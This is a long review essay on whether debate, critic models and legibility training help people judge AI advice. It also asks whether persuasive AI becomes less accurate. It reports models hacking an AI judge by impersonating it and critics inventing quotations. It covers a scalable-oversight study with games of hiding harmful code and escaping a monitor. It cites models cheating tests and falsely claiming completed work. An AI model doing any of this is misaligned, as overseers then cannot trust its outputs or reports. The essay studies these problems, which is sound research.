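In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to win debates about QuALITY stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that could read only the passages the debaters quoted. The fully trained debaters made the judge's verdicts four percentage points more accurate. The researchers also trained consultants, who argued without an opponent. Training raised the share of cases in which the consultants convinced the judge from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

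The two kinds of training seem to have taught different habits. Debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted from the story, while consultants tended to quote less and repeated themselves more. The debaters who did best with the original judge also did best with a different AI judge, GPT-4o. This was much less true of the consultants, so they probably learned some tricks that worked mainly on the original judge.

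Rebuttals added little to judges' accuracy, which was 77% in debates and 75% when judges read two consultants' speeches side by side. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing the evidence for both answers, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments with more persuasive debaters.

### The DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported a larger test of training by debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One AI, Alice, solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and another, Bob, criticised the solution. Both were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions, with no human judges. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and it was not updated during training, so it could not learn from its mistakes.

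The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If it sided with her six times, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers compared this setup with training Alice alone to satisfy the same judge, and with rewarding her directly for matching the true answers. In the first two setups, they used the true answers only to measure what was happening.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when she trained alone with the judge, 74.7% when she trained against Bob, and 77.3% when she trained on the true answers. Debate with Bob therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a fallible judge instead of the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The 2.1-point gain is less certain than the team's statistics suggest, because the team counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

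The larger benefit of training with Bob came after Alice's accuracy peaked. When Alice trained alone, the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth, and her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right from wrong for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without the true answers cannot tell when to stop training, so it matters a great deal that training too long with Bob does little harm.

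Without an opponent, Alice learned to add text that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Reward hacking set in sooner when the team trained Alice on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest that the judge may have much the same weakness on every question, whereas mathematical skill has to fit the particular problem. If so, an AI that finds a phrase that impresses ministers could use it in advice on probation, ports and trade while learning little about any of them.

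Two simpler remedies failed. Alice's accuracy peaked lower and fell faster when she had to write her solution in short numbered steps. She also hacked the judge faster when it chose the better of two solutions instead of assessing one at a time.

### When the critic hacks the judge

Debate does not remove the incentive to hack the judge, because Bob has it too: he gets more reward whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if the answer is right. In the early trials where critics learned to win by writing more, Bob ended up winning on almost every problem and Alice's accuracy collapsed, according to the blog post that accompanies *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers prevented this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

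A word limit also restricts honest critics. Bob might need more than 150 words to explain a subtle flaw in a proof, and a critic of a probation reform could easily need several pages.

Even with the limit, Bob did not follow the researchers' instructions to confirm right answers and raise only errors that mattered. Early in training he often conceded, but later he rarely did. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

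The team also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply, though she also began using capital letters and making accusations. With the normal judge, a reply had made no difference. So an extra round may help most when the judge cannot work through the problem alone, as with much strategic advice.

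In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or opposing her. He did not see the true answers, so he had to work out whether she was right. He improved slowly. A different version of the test showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for Bob to learn from.

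The team can tolerate some of Bob's dishonesty because they discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. The blog post compares him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as he can whether or not his client is guilty. But a minister who uses a critic trained like Bob to help her judge a plan has to listen to it, and its training has rewarded it for making right answers look wrong.

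### Why another experiment found more hacking

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also used an AI judge, seems less encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the AI's solutions to mathematics problems became more accurate, but critics learned to make spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training.

An AI can learn from a judge who keeps falling for bad objections, because training only requires that right answers earn a higher reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose the critic's tricks lead the judge to reject 80% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Right solutions are still accepted four times as often (20% against 5%), so the AI has a reason to get the answer right. But a reader could learn very little from a rejection. If she was 50% confident in a solution, its rejection should lower her confidence only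 to 46%.

The DeepMind team attribute the different results partly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems it was given, and its solutions were already easy to judge. The DeepMind team think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how much the model could reason. DeepMind's problems were harder, so both Alice and Bob had more to learn. No true objection to a right answer should change the verdict, so training may reward critics more for spurious objections when most answers are right.

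The word limits probably also contributed, since DeepMind's own critics dominated the game when there were no limits. The experiments differed in their models, problems, judges and training methods, so they cannot show which difference mattered most.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. The DeepMind team found that an untrained critic gave no improvement over having no critic. But they cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) in which adding a critic made answers more accurate, and choosing the critic's most successful arguments added little further improvement. If an untrained critic is good enough, developers could avoid teaching it to exploit the judge.

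### Rewarding arguments that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach is to train the AI to write arguments that are easy to check, a property that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their work at OpenAI began with a different problem, that an AI can become harder to judge even when its training rewards only right answers.

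Researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for the right final answer regardless of whether people could follow its work. It became more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. When people had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, they made more mistakes and took longer than with solutions from before the training.

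The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The game has several rounds, each with two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds and the true answers.
2. The prover learns two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

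The sneaky solutions expose the verifier's weaknesses, so the next round can correct them. DeepMind's judge was never corrected this way. As the game went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find a wrong solution that convinced the verifier, and the helpful prover became more accurate.

The improvement partly carried over to people. By the end of training, those given 45 seconds to judge a solution were about as accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as on the original model's, even though the helpful prover got far more problems right. It still got fewer right than the model trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

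People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which contained subtler mistakes in later rounds. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it is what one would expect if people and the small model miss similar errors. The same method can therefore produce one AI whose right arguments are easier to follow and another whose wrong arguments are harder to catch, so developers have to be sure which one they are using.

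The gap in ability between the two models also mattered. The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-follow provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. The researchers did not tune every version equally, so these limits are rough.

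They also tried the game without roles, rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then used its solutions to train the next verifier. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. But people were no better at judging the solutions from later rounds, although this evidence also comes from a flawed pilot.

Legibility training is hard to use for strategic advice mainly because both stages need the true answers. Training the verifier requires knowing which solutions were wrong, and the prover's reward depends partly on whether its answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on many subjects with known answers would stay legible on others, but they tested only school mathematics. DeepMind's failed attempt with short numbered steps suggests that neat formatting is a poor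 substitute for the full prover-verifier game.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the loss in accuracy could be avoided by having one model solve the problem by any method and a second turn its work into an explanation people can follow. That would suit a mathematical proof, which a reader can check in full. But a minister who has to rely on the AI's competence could not tell from the clarity of the second model's explanation how well the first model had reasoned.

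## Do persuasiveness and correctness come apart as advisors grow more capable?

A model can become more persuasive while becoming less accurate, but this seems to depend more on how developers train and instruct it than on how capable it is. Efforts to make models more persuasive have often made their claims less accurate. Larger models with the same training, however, have been both more persuasive and more accurate. Researchers know less about whether, as an advisor improves, people get worse at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

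### Two advisors

It is easy to confuse how often an advisor is right, how well a judge tells right advice from wrong, and how much of the advice she accepts is wrong. Suppose a minister gets 1,000 recommendations from each of two advisors. Advisor A is right 60% of the time, and it convinces her 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Advisor B is right 90% of the time and convinces her 95% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

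| | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 600 | 900 |
| Right ones she accepts | 480 | 855 |
| Wrong ones she accepts | 160 | 95 |
| Share of accepted advice that is wrong | 25% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1 |

Reading B's arguments no longer helps her. If she accepted all of B's recommendations without reading the arguments, 10% would still be wrong. But she is better off with B, because she accepts more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones.

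This assumes that their mistakes are equally serious. If each right recommendation she accepts gains the country 1 unit and each wrong one loses it 1, A's advice produces a net gain of 320 units and B's produces 760. B becomes the worse advisor only if each of its mistakes loses more than about 5.6 units, which could happen if she trusts B with bigger decisions because it is usually right.

It also matters whether B's mistakes occur together. If B advises on ten reforms and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, one will fail on average, and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, for example that companies respond to payment by results, the chance that they all fail could be 10%. The average is still one failure, but a country can recover from one failed reform much more easily than from ten.

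The minister would also be less likely to notice if B became less accurate. If A's accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, she would accept 520 of its recommendations instead of 640, and that drop might alert her. She would accept 950 of B's recommendations even if its accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, and half of those would then be wrong. So relying on B makes sense when its mistakes would be small, reversible and unrelated to each other, and when she has some evidence besides its arguments that it is still usually right.

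### Making a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults to test what makes models persuasive. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these people with others who had no such conversation. They also used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the persuading models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

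The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of claims that were accurate, both in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's original training | +1.8 | Higher |
| Picking the reply most likely to persuade | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
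| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |

The first row is the best evidence about size alone, because its open models differed in size but received the same conversational training. Persuasiveness and accuracy both rose with size. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the link between size and persuasion was too weak to distinguish from chance, and accuracy varied a lot. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for a far smaller open model.

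For the second row, the AI wrote at least twelve replies at each turn, and a reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive, similar to the example of the AI with ten drafts. This lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy differed much more between the two versions of GPT-4o. They are thought to be about the same size, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained them.

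The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes the result as a trade-off in which more persuasive models tend to be less accurate. The trade-off holds for most of the methods, but not for model size. The experiments also suggest that persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on whether they were true. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive.

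The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. At the accuracy rates they measured, that is roughly 16 true claims and 10 false ones with the instruction, compared with at most 8 true and 2 false without it. Perhaps the model ran out of relevant facts and produced false claims instead.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16% for the average condition.

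These figures measure the accuracy of the claims, not whether the conclusions were right. People disagree about political positions even when they agree on the facts, and an AI can support a good policy with a false statistic. So the study is good evidence that pushing a model to persuade can make its premises less accurate, but only indirect evidence that the model would recommend worse policies.

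### Persuading with accurate claims

A newer model has largely avoided the loss of accuracy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same instruction to persuade with facts and had it talk to 1,500 British adults about 60 of the earlier issues. It made about two checkable claims per message, nearly three times the earlier average, and 95.7% of them were accurate, compared with 62% for GPT-4o under that instruction. People who did not know about the chatbot's instructions still moved 12.6 points towards its position.

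The comparison isn't a controlled test of the two models, because the researchers chose issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive and checked the claims more than a year later, when different information was online. But the gap in accuracy is large, and it shows a model can be very persuasive without saying much that is false. Being persuaded is still poor evidence that a policy is right if the model could argue as convincingly against it by choosing other accurate facts.

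Models have also become more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AIs still moved people 4.6 points further. Their advantage over the debaters disappeared when they had to keep each message to about 50 words and take about 90 seconds to reply, though by then the debaters had also practised against an AI.

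The limit reduced the AIs' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

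Some of the AIs were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others much less so. An AI that makes more claims will probably persuade people more whether or not it is accurate, so its accuracy depends much more on its developers than on pressure from its audience.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested persuasion on quiz questions with known answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people paid to persuade, whether it argued for right answers or wrong ones. Its arguments for right answers made quiz takers more accurate, and its arguments for wrong answers made them less accurate. If an advisor becomes more persuasive by the same number of percentage points when it is right and when it is wrong, its likelihood ratio moves closer to 1, so being persuaded by it is weaker evidence of whether it is right.

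### Warnings and delays

People who become harder to persuade don't necessarily become better judges. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told some participants only that they were talking to an AI, which made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. They showed others the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. This cut the shift in their opinions roughly in half, to 6.3 points.

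The warning seems to have reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, even though nearly all the chatbot's claims were accurate. Suppose a similar warning halved a minister's chance of accepting any recommendation, from 80% to 40% for right ones and from 60% to 30% for wrong ones. She would accept half as much bad advice but also half as much good advice, so her likelihood ratio would stay at 1.3. To raise the ratio, she would have to use the warning to look for particular omissions or errors.

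Time has a similar effect. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again after five to ten months, the AIs' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A minister who puts off a decision may no longer be swayed by a bad argument, but she will probably also forget much of a good one. The delay is more useful if her officials spend it checking the claims.

### When the judge falls behind

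Most people will not become much better judges as AI models improve, so the gap in ability between them may grow. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied such gaps by having models of different abilities play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In the debate game, a judge chooses between two debaters. In the third game, one model hides harmful behaviour in a program and another tries to detect it. In the fourth, a wargame, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while another AI monitors it.

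The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also rated each model separately as an overseer and as an adversary in each game.

Projecting from lines fitted to the results, they estimated how often people could successfully oversee an AI 400 points above the starting model by using a chain of trusted models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one. With the best number of steps, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the wargame. Elasky and colleagues note that debate had the highest success rate, but a debate judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, while random players almost never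 win the other games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore only slightly better than guessing.

Someone whose own ability stays the same can learn more from how the scores changed with ability. More capable debaters were about as hard to judge as less capable ones. The debate projection is low because weaker judges did worse, not because stronger debaters fooled judges more often. In the wargame, more capable AIs were no better at escaping. In Mafia, more capable models were better at avoiding detection, but models improved even faster at detecting the enemy.

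More capable models also won more often at hiding harmful behaviour in programs, but mainly because they were more likely to write something that worked. Among working attempts, Engels and colleagues found that those by stronger models did not deceive the overseer more often. Greater capability therefore made deception clearly harder to detect in only one of the four games.

All the judges in the study were AIs. Human judges might do better, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker models. The researchers also instructed the models to deceive, and a model that had learned deception in training might be better at it. Finally, the study measured capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which depend on which answers people like, so the ratings may partly measure persuasiveness.

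### When greater skill helps the judge

Greater skill has also helped judges find errors. Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, and Arnesen and colleagues improved an AI judge's accuracy by training debaters to win. Elasky and colleagues cite studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, although some critiques described problems that didn't exist.

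These results depend on having an opponent or critic, which most people who ask an AI for advice do not have. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who reviews one model's answer is much like a judge in consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Persuasiveness can therefore harm a minister who hears only one AI, even though it can help her when two AIs compete.

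But consultancy experiments make a single advisor look worse than it would usually be, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges accepted about 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. At those rates, 31% of accepted answers would be wrong if the consultant were right half the time, but only about 5% if it were right 90% of the time. A good advisor's real figure would probably be higher than 5%, because its remaining mistakes are likely to be unusually hard to spot.

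### Errors in AI research

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of Britain's AI Security Institute examine a plan to have AI systems do the research needed to make the next, more capable AI safe, in a setting where nobody can safely learn from mistakes. The research would end in an estimate of how likely the new AI is to be covertly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be convincing and badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

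Producing it would involve many hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic mistakes. Recognising a bus in a photograph also lacks clear criteria, but people nearly always get it right. Nineteenth-century physicists, however, widely and wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Experiments eventually corrected them, but a developer that wrongly judged an AI safe might discover the mistake only after releasing it.

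Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch than errors in human research.

**Training for approval.** Training an AI to win reviewers' approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. This reason has the best experimental support of the five. People also write to please reviewers, so AI and human advisors differ only in degree here.

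An AI might make a mistake that no human researcher would make, so reviewers would not think to look for it. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that researchers were checking whether it was scheming. But unfamiliar mistakes can also be easier to catch. Human reviewers share many blind spots with human authors, but they may immediately notice an error they would never make themselves. Either effect could be larger, and Bowkis and colleagues offer an example but no measurement.

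Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all rely on the same false assumption. Suppose ten papers each find that an AI is safe, and each is twice as likely to find this if the AI is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, together they raise a 50% probability of safety to 99.9%, but if they all depend on one test and add nothing to each other, they raise it only to 67%. Human researchers share assumptions too, as the physicists did, but they don't usually share an entire education. Using different models may help less than one would hope, since Levina and her colleagues found that seven models mostly recommended the same fashionable strategies.

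AI systems can produce more research than people have time to read. A reviewer with ten hours can spend an hour on each of ten papers, but only three minutes on each of two hundred. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that people were persuaded by large numbers of claims whether or not the claims were true, which makes this more worrying. The reviewer could ask for only the ten most important papers, but would then have to trust the AI's choice of what mattered.

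**Arguments that people cannot follow.** A very capable AI might use concepts or patterns that nobody else understands, though this is the most speculative of the five reasons. An argument that nobody can follow may not convince anyone, and a cautious reviewer would reject it, perhaps losing a correct result. It becomes dangerous if people accept it because the AI has been right before, or because they expect a rival to use the result if they don't.

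Together, these reasons make it plausible that reviewers will catch a smaller share of an AI's errors, but fewer errors could still get through if the AI makes fewer to begin with. Suppose human researchers make 20 mistakes in 100 papers and reviewers catch half, so 10 remain. If AI researchers make 8 mistakes in 100 papers and reviewers catch only a quarter, 6 remain. Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than human research. Their point about shared assumptions may matter more, because six mistakes with one cause could do more harm than ten unrelated ones.

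Current models still make many errors that people can detect. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task 29% of the time. Researchers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. They would not have that advantage when judging a safety assessment or a policy recommendation.

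### Well-meaning but wrong

An AI that sincerely wants to help could still persuade people of something false. This risk is especially serious in moral philosophy, which has no agreed way to check whether a conclusion is right. If a developer trained the AI on philosophers' approval ratings and it became extremely good at convincing them, people might adopt its mistaken principles and build lasting institutions around them.

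An AI might have trouble convincing most philosophers of a wrong answer, because they look for flaws in one another's arguments for a living and still disagree on many old questions. But their disagreement might also persist because they have no reliable way to recognise a right answer. If an AI ended the disagreement, their agreement alone would not show whether it had found the truth or only a better way to persuade them.

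One proposed remedy is to penalise the AI whenever it convinces people of something that researchers can prove false, so that it learns to be less persuasive when it is wrong. But this requires questions with provable answers, which are scarce in moral philosophy, and the AI might learn to avoid false arguments only on questions it expects someone to check.

Others are more hopeful about strategic advice from AI. They point out that people already rely on commentators and experts with serious weaknesses, some of whom are popular because they market themselves well. Much respected strategic analysis is based on public information and careful reasoning, and an AI might do this kind of analysis as well as people do, or better. If an AI were twice as good as the best human strategists and safer to rely on, people would benefit from listening to it, even if they couldn't check everything it wrote.

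This is a sound argument for preferring Advisor B to Advisor A if people know that the AI really is better. Persuasiveness can even be useful, because people are unlikely to follow good advice that doesn't convince them. But it is hard to know that the AI is better, since a persuasive AI would seem better to its readers whether or not it was.

Using AI advisors gradually limits the harm from early mistakes, but trust is harder to build this way than it has been with self-driving cars. Anyone can see that a car has crashed, while a country may follow a poor strategy for years without finding out that another would have worked better. People can use a moderately capable AI to help them decide whether to rely on a stronger one, but its approval will add little if it shares the stronger one's mistaken assumptions.

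### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test these claims more directly with questions whose answers they know but the judges and AIs do not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends, and questions that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. Carro and colleagues call a similar arrangement "sandwiching", because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-expert it advises and that of the expert who supplies the right answer.

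The experiment would need advisors at several levels of capability, with one version of each model trained to win approval and another trained to give correct answers. Each advisor would choose which answer to recommend instead of arguing for an assigned one. Some judges would see only the recommendation, some would also read the advisor's argument, and others would read both the argument and a critic's response.

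The researchers would then measure how often each advisor was right, how often judges accepted its right and wrong recommendations, and what share of the accepted recommendations were wrong. They would also record how serious the mistakes were and whether different advisors made the same ones. If judges' likelihood ratio fell as capability rose in both versions, capability itself would be part of the problem. If it fell only in the version that learned to win approval, developers could probably prevent much of the problem. If judges who read the arguments did no better than those who saw only the recommendations, the arguments would not be helping them decide.

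Such an experiment would have to be large, because better advisors make fewer mistakes. Researchers would need about 100 wrong recommendations to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often judges accept them. An advisor that is right 60% of the time would produce that many in 250 recommendations, but one that is right 95% of the time would need 2,000. Researchers could use fewer recommendations by choosing questions they expected the AI to get wrong, as in the experiment with BCG consultants, but they would then need a separate sample of ordinary questions to find out how often the AI is wrong.

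## Do experiments with known answers tell us about advice that has none?

The experiments are a better guide to where people will fail than to where they will succeed. If people cannot recognise the right answer when it is in a story or a textbook, they will probably do no better when it depends on what happens over the next ten years. But people who judge well when the answer is in a story may be relying on help that is rarely available for strategic questions, such as a passage that settles the dispute. When informed people have argued at length about questions that nobody can answer yet, they have mostly kept the views they started with.

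### What changes without an answer key

Nearly every experiment on judging AI arguments uses questions with known answers, because researchers could not otherwise count the judges' mistakes. Strategic questions differ from these in several ways, not all of which make the judge's task harder.

Strategic advice is harder to judge without a text to quote from, since people judged debates most accurately when they could see verified quotes. Strategic arguments can quote some documents, such as contracts and budgets, but these seldom settle the question.

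Judging is also harder when the premises are forecasts, because neither the minister nor an opposing AI can look up what will happen. If she is considering private probation contracts, she can still check how often similar forecasts have come true. If 3 of 20 earlier schemes met their targets, she should start out about 15% confident in the next one, however well the AI argues for it. This requires an honest list of the 20 schemes but no special knowledge.

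When a decision depends on values as well as facts, a minister can weigh the values herself, because she knows better than any AI how much extra crime she would accept to save £100 million. But an AI can disguise a doubtful forecast as a matter of priorities, for example by telling her that anyone who values innovation should support the contracts. She can separate the forecasts from the values by asking opposing advisors to predict the same figures. If both expect reoffending to fall by 2% and disagree only about whether that is worth the cost, she can decide without working out which of them knows more.

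When several answers are defensible, people are less likely to choose badly, but they also find it harder to notice bad arguments. If three of five options would work about equally well, choosing at random gives a good result 60% of the time, and a fluent AI does little harm by moving the minister from one good option to another. But she can no longer test herself by asking for the best case for each option, because finding two good plans convincing doesn't prove that she has made a mistake. Most experiments also include a correct answer among the options, whereas a cabinet may be choosing between two bad plans.

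### Months of argument

Ministers usually have more time than the people in these experiments, who often had minutes. By contrast, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), was a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of global disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some were experts on these risks and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

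The groups exchanged millions of words and hardly converged. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular, to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report that the "concerned" group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. The researchers had chosen people who disagreed, so these participants may have been harder to persuade than most.

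The participants may have considered each other's arguments seriously and still changed their estimates only a little. Suppose an argument for concern is twice as likely to convince people if the danger is real than if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 2. It should raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to only 0.24%, a barely visible change, but a concerned person's from 20% to 33%. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence with a ratio of about 208, or nearly eight independent arguments each with a ratio of 2. People who start so far apart can each respond sensibly to an argument and still disagree about what to do.

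But sensible updating cannot explain why the groups started so far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or failed to engage, and both expected fairly similar things to happen by 2030. The researchers attributed the disagreement more to differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that an unprecedented claim needs very strong evidence. Concerned participants tended to think that people would struggle to control AI systems more capable than themselves, so they found the prospect of catastrophe less surprising.

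Part of the dispute was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. When the question covered that period and a wider range of severe harms, the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. This agreement would not help a government much, because someone who expects trouble in 600 years will recommend different policies now from someone who expects it in 20.

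### When some of the answers arrived

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the scores that AI models later achieved on three tests.

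| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

These results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but it is hard to say by how much. If the three results were independent, they would be about 17 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they all reflect one development, that language models improved faster than expected, the ratio could be as low as 3.

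They also bear only indirectly on the question that divided the groups. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't destroy humanity. Nor would the scores help someone decide whom to trust about extinction, because the two groups did equally well on the full set of questions despite their very different views.

The participants in the smaller study had looked for a short-term question that would do better. One of the best they found was whether, before 2030, an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

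### When to trust an expert's intuition

A reader's feeling that an argument is right is a kind of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular enough that some cues predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighters and nurses can often meet both conditions. People who pick individual shares or make long-term political forecasts cannot, because the events they predict are too irregular. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can feel sure of an intuition even when they haven't met the conditions.

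A minister who has read hundreds of policy proposals has had plenty of practice judging them, but she has rarely learned which of the rejected ones would have worked. The feedback she got was about which proposals her colleagues liked and which embarrassed the government. So even if her sense of a good argument helps her predict what will get through cabinet, it may be a poor guide to what will reduce crime.

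An AI has a similar problem. It has read far more about past policies than any minister, but most of that text records what people thought of a policy, not a fair test of whether it worked. Developers could give a model a lot of feedback on short-term forecasts, which would help it with similar questions. Kahneman and Klein note that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and have no skill at others, without noticing where their skill ends. An AI that forecasts next month's inflation well may be no better than anyone else at predicting the effects of a new kind of contract.

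### Arguing for a view the model doesn't hold

Researchers can also use questions with no known answers and measure something other than accuracy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had AI models debate moral dilemmas and contentious opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked each of four models for its view five times, then asked again in different words. Of 300 questions, they kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording.

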